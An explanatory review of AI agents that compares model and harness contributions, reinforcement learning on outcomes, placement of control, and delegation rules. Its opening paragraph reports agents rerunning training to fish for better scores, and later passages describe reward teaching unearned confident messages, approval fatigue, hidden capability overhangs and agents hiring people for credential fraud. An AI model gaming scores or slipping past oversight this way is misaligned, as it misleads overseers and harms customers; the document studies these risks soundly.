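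The two original agents also inflated their results by each repeating nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. The records show that both recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Better reasoning may not prevent this kind of false success, since the agents understood the statistics well enough to exploit them.

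### Better models or better harnesses

A rise in an agent's score could come from its model, its harness or both. The cleanest way to find out is to change one and hold the other fixed.

SWE-agent, from 2024, is the best-known early test of a harness. It gave GPT-4 Turbo a set of commands, designed for a language model, for searching, viewing and editing files. Zhu and Cai report that it solved 12.5% of the software problems in SWE-bench. On a smaller set of problems, the same model solved 18% with these commands and 11% with only the ordinary command line.

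Later work by the SWE-agent team suggests that a strong model matters more than special commands. The commands helped in 2024, but the team's mini-SWE-agent went back to the ordinary command line, and two years later it solves at least 74% of SWE-bench Verified with recent models. That is far better than SWE-agent did in 2024, and the difference between the two sets of problems is hardly enough to explain the increase.

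Harnesses still make a large difference to weaker models, as Mingbird's 19-point advantage over opencode with the same four-billion-parameter model suggests. ACCORD's results allow a more careful comparison, because they cover two models in the same two harnesses. On the harder AppWorld tasks, the success rates were:

| Model | Ordinary ReAct loop | With ACCORD | Gain from the harness |
|---|---|---|---|
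| GPT-5-mini | 42.0% | 62.6% | 20.6 points |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 73.4% | 84.2% | 10.8 points |
| Gain from the model | 31.4 points | 21.6 points | |

Changing the model helped more than changing the harness. Claude, the stronger model, gained only about half as many points from ACCORD as GPT-5-mini did, but it also had fewer failures left to prevent. ACCORD removed 41% of Claude's failures and 36% of GPT-5-mini's, so by that measure it was at least as useful to the stronger model. The smaller point gain therefore doesn't show that harnesses will soon stop mattering.

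Adding more software around a model does not always help. In the comparison by Salman and colleagues, OpenClaw scored six points higher than NanoBot, but the 95% interval ran from −3 to 15 points, so the result doesn't establish a difference. On a smaller set of tasks with fuller records, both fully completed 26%, but OpenClaw typically took about three times as long and used 19 times as much memory at its peak. The main benchmark's records don't include complete model settings, so its results don't cleanly isolate the effect of the surrounding software.

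METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers randomly assigned participants to Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active work to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Fable 5, the newer model, clearly seems more useful, but people directed the work in both groups.

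Supervising an agent takes time, and a capable model does not always save enough to make up for it. Salman and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which 16 experienced developers took 19% longer with AI tools from early 2025, although they had expected to be faster. A later METR study found signs of a speed-up with newer agents but could not estimate its size reliably.

Published scores often don't separate the two causes. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the ARC Prize team's interactive reasoning test, with an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning between steps. MindStudio, which sells software for building agents, objects that the launch chart compares this score with those of older models tested under less favourable conditions. The adapter may well reflect how people use the product, but part of the increase could come from keeping state that the earlier tests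 discarded.

Companies increasingly train a model together with the harness it will use, which makes even careful comparisons harder to interpret. If a model has learned one harness's tools and conventions, moving it to another changes both the software and how well the model fits it. The evidence suggests that most of the gains in coding come from better models, but it doesn't show how well those models would act if they had never practised in a harness.

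### What training on results adds

A model that learns to predict text adjusts its parameters to make the next token more likely, given the text before it. Training minimises

−Σ<sub>t</sub> log π(x<sub>t</sub> | x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>t−1</sub>)

where x<sub>t</sub> is the token at position t in text that somebody has already written. Nothing in this formula depends on what happens if the model acts on its prediction.

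In reinforcement learning, the model acts first. The harness carries out its actions and a grader scores the outcome with a reward R. A basic version then changes the model's parameters in the direction

(R − b) Σ<sub>t</sub> ∇ log π(a<sub>t</sub> | c<sub>t</sub>)

c<sub>t</sub> is the context at step t, and a<sub>t</sub> is the action the model chose. The term ∇ log π is the change in parameters that would make that action more likely, and b is the average reward. Training makes all the actions in an attempt more likely if its reward is above average, and less likely if it is below.

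Suppose an airline agent checks the payment record after only 10% of its refund requests, because the staff transcripts it learned from seldom mention checking, and that it completes 90% of tasks when it checks and 60% when it doesn't. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average reward is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.63. Attempts with a check average 0.27 above this, and attempts without one average 0.03 below it, so training on this reward makes the agent check more often. Imitating the transcripts more accurately would leave the rate at 10%.

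Practice therefore gives the model more than extra examples. The model learns from the situations its own actions produce, with the tools it will use, and training discourages the choices that led to failed attempts. Practice can also teach the model to handle functions the harness would otherwise perform, such as stopping and recovery, as Sainburg and Weinreb expect. In a modest example, Schmied and colleagues' small models tried more buttons after such training.

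The formula applies the same R − b to every action in an attempt, so a success also reinforces the poor decisions made along the way. R also reflects only what the grader measures. If a confident message earns the reward even when no refund was issued, the model learns to write confident messages.

Training on results also requires results that can be scored. Newsroom America, summarising *MIT Technology Review*, attributes much of the progress in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning on answers that software can check. A choice of research direction can't be scored this way, or can be scored only years later. This plausibly explains why Claude can port half a million lines of code while Epoch's staff would reject its experiment designs, but it is unproved, because judgement tasks also have vaguer standards and often depend on knowledge that nobody wrote down for the agent.

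The strongest agents no longer rely on linguistic competence alone, so their success can't show that the ability to describe and predict actions was enough for acting. But it does show that a language model can acquire much of what it lacked without being replaced by a different kind of system.

### Learning from experience

David Silver and Richard Sutton argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that agents must learn mainly from their own interactions, because human data will run out and can't contain discoveries that people have not made. They want agents that learn continuously over years and act through more than conversation. They also want rewards to come from measurable effects in the world rather than a person's opinion of a proposed action. For example, a health assistant might learn from changes in its user's sleep and heart rate.

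One of their examples is AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for proving mathematical theorems. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by working with a program that checked each one, which gave it practice that imitation could not have provided.

Defenders of language models can accept nearly all of this and reply that current agents already have experience of acting, because they learn from text and then practise on tasks with real tools. On this view, text is a good place to start, since an agent that began with random keystrokes would probably never port a program. AlphaProof itself built on a pretrained language model.

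Silver and Sutton's best reply is that this practice normally ends before the agent starts work. A released model's parameters don't change as it works, so whatever it learns on the job has to go into its notes. GLM-5.3-Flash had a notebook while it ran vending machines but still repeated mistakes it had already corrected.

Defenders can answer that notes may be enough for a better model, since GPT-6.1 Sol, using the same kind of notebook, beat a conventional program at the same business. Developers can also train the next model on records of one model's work. That is slow and doesn't help the customer whose refund is late today, but it is still learning from the results of actions.

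The two sides disagree mainly about when agents need experience, rather than whether they need it. The 2026 results strongly favour starting from text, but also support Silver and Sutton's claim that text alone leaves a lot out. Nobody has shown that an agent must keep changing its parameters while it works. The most useful evidence would come from long tests that compare a model with fixed parameters and good notes against one that continues to train.

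### Where to put control

If training can move control into the model, developers have to decide how much to move. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* describes three pathways, which differ in where a system keeps its goals, permissions, memory, stopping rules and means of recovery.

Developers of *bounded services* leave these with people. Examples include Eric Drexler's proposal for AI services and Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI, a system meant to explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. An airline's model might read the booking, explain that the fare isn't refundable and draft a reply, while a member of staff decides whether to cancel. The model has little autonomy, and the airline can stop any action before it happens. But the model can still influence the person who acts. Staff who approve its drafts all day may stop reading them, which would leave the model in control of cancellations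 in practice.

A typical language-model agent divides control between the model and a harness. This division, called the Cartesian cut, has both advantages and liabilities. The agent can complete an airline refund without staff, and the airline can still block its commands. Adding checks gives people more oversight but makes the agent depend more on the details of the software.

An *integrated agent* also learns most of its control. Earlier examples include MuZero and Dreamer, which learned to predict the consequences of moves in games and used those predictions to choose moves, and robot models that turn images and instructions directly into movements. Such an agent should recover better from unexpected events, because it has learned from many of them. But it is harder to build, since varied practice in realistic environments is expensive. If its rule for when to stop exists only in its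 parameters, nobody can read that rule or change it with a setting.

Sainburg and Weinreb treat the pathways as parts of a continuum and don't recommend one. They say the case for integrating control would weaken if agents with harnesses could handle long tasks reliably despite small changes to the software, and the case against it would weaken if people found ways to audit integrated agents as their autonomy grew. They add that companies may sell the model and harness as one product, in which case customers could no longer see the boundary between them.

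The port of Bun suggests that the middle pathway can accomplish a lot when the environment provides good checks. Epoch's results suggest that judgement is harder to supply from outside, because no one can write a stopping rule for an experiment without knowing what would make it informative.

### Inability as evidence of safety

The sensitivity to harnesses weakens the argument that an agent is safe to release because it failed every test of some dangerous task. Those failures show only that the model didn't do the task in the harness the developer tried, and it might succeed in another.

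The error could be large. ACCORD's two general instructions raised GPT-5-mini's score on the harder AppWorld tasks by 18 points without changing the model. If the task had been breaking into a computer network, anyone with access to the model could have obtained the extra ability by rewriting a prompt. Sainburg and Weinreb call this hidden ability a *capability overhang*.

Negative results are still useful. Evaluators can try several strong harnesses, provide hints and give the model more time, and failures become more informative as these conditions improve. Fable 5's failure to match the human training method with the paper in its prompt is stronger evidence than its failure without the paper. But the result still applies only to the harnesses people have tried.

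Permissions protect better because they don't depend on what the model is unable to do. An agent without a password for the payment system can't issue refunds through it, however much its harness improves. But an agent that can't open an account itself might pay someone to open it. Zhu and Cai describe RentAHuman, a marketplace where an authenticated agent can post a job, accept an applicant and release the payment. In one study they cite, 99 of 303 jobs on the site came through software channels, and the site's jobs included credential fraud and impersonation. The study covers one site at one time, so it doesn't show how common this is.

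### Justified delegation

Zhu and Cai propose a rule, *justified delegation*, for deciding how much freedom to give an agent. Under this rule, people should widen an agent's scope of action only where evidence supports provenance (a traceable record of where information and instructions came from), limits on the agent's authority, detection of failures, safe recovery, and human control suited to the risk. They offer this as a heuristic, not a certifiable score.

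Under this rule, an agent's permissions don't follow from its general ability. An airline could first let the agent read bookings, then let it cancel tickets that qualify for a full refund, with a check of the payment record after each cancellation. It would leave non-refundable tickets until last, because no recovery procedure can reliably get the customer's seat back. By the same reasoning, letting an agent rewrite half a million lines of code can be easier to justify than letting it cancel one economy fare, because the developer still has the old program and can run the tests again.

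Human control needs to be tested separately. Zhu and Cai warn that approval requests may be too frequent or too technical, or may arrive after the important decision. People get used to approving requests, and a confident recommendation makes approval easier. An airline that requires staff to approve every cancellation should therefore test how often they catch a bad one, for example by inserting some ineligible requests. If staff approve most of these, the approval step mainly delays cancellations.

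The proposal sets no threshold for how much evidence is enough, and airlines, programmers and hospitals would reasonably choose different ones. Waiting for that evidence may also leave customers worse off, with slow human service instead of an agent that makes occasional mistakes. The evidence also goes out of date quickly, because a new model or a reworded tool description can change what the agent does. The airline would have to repeat its tests after each change, including changes meant to make the agent safer.
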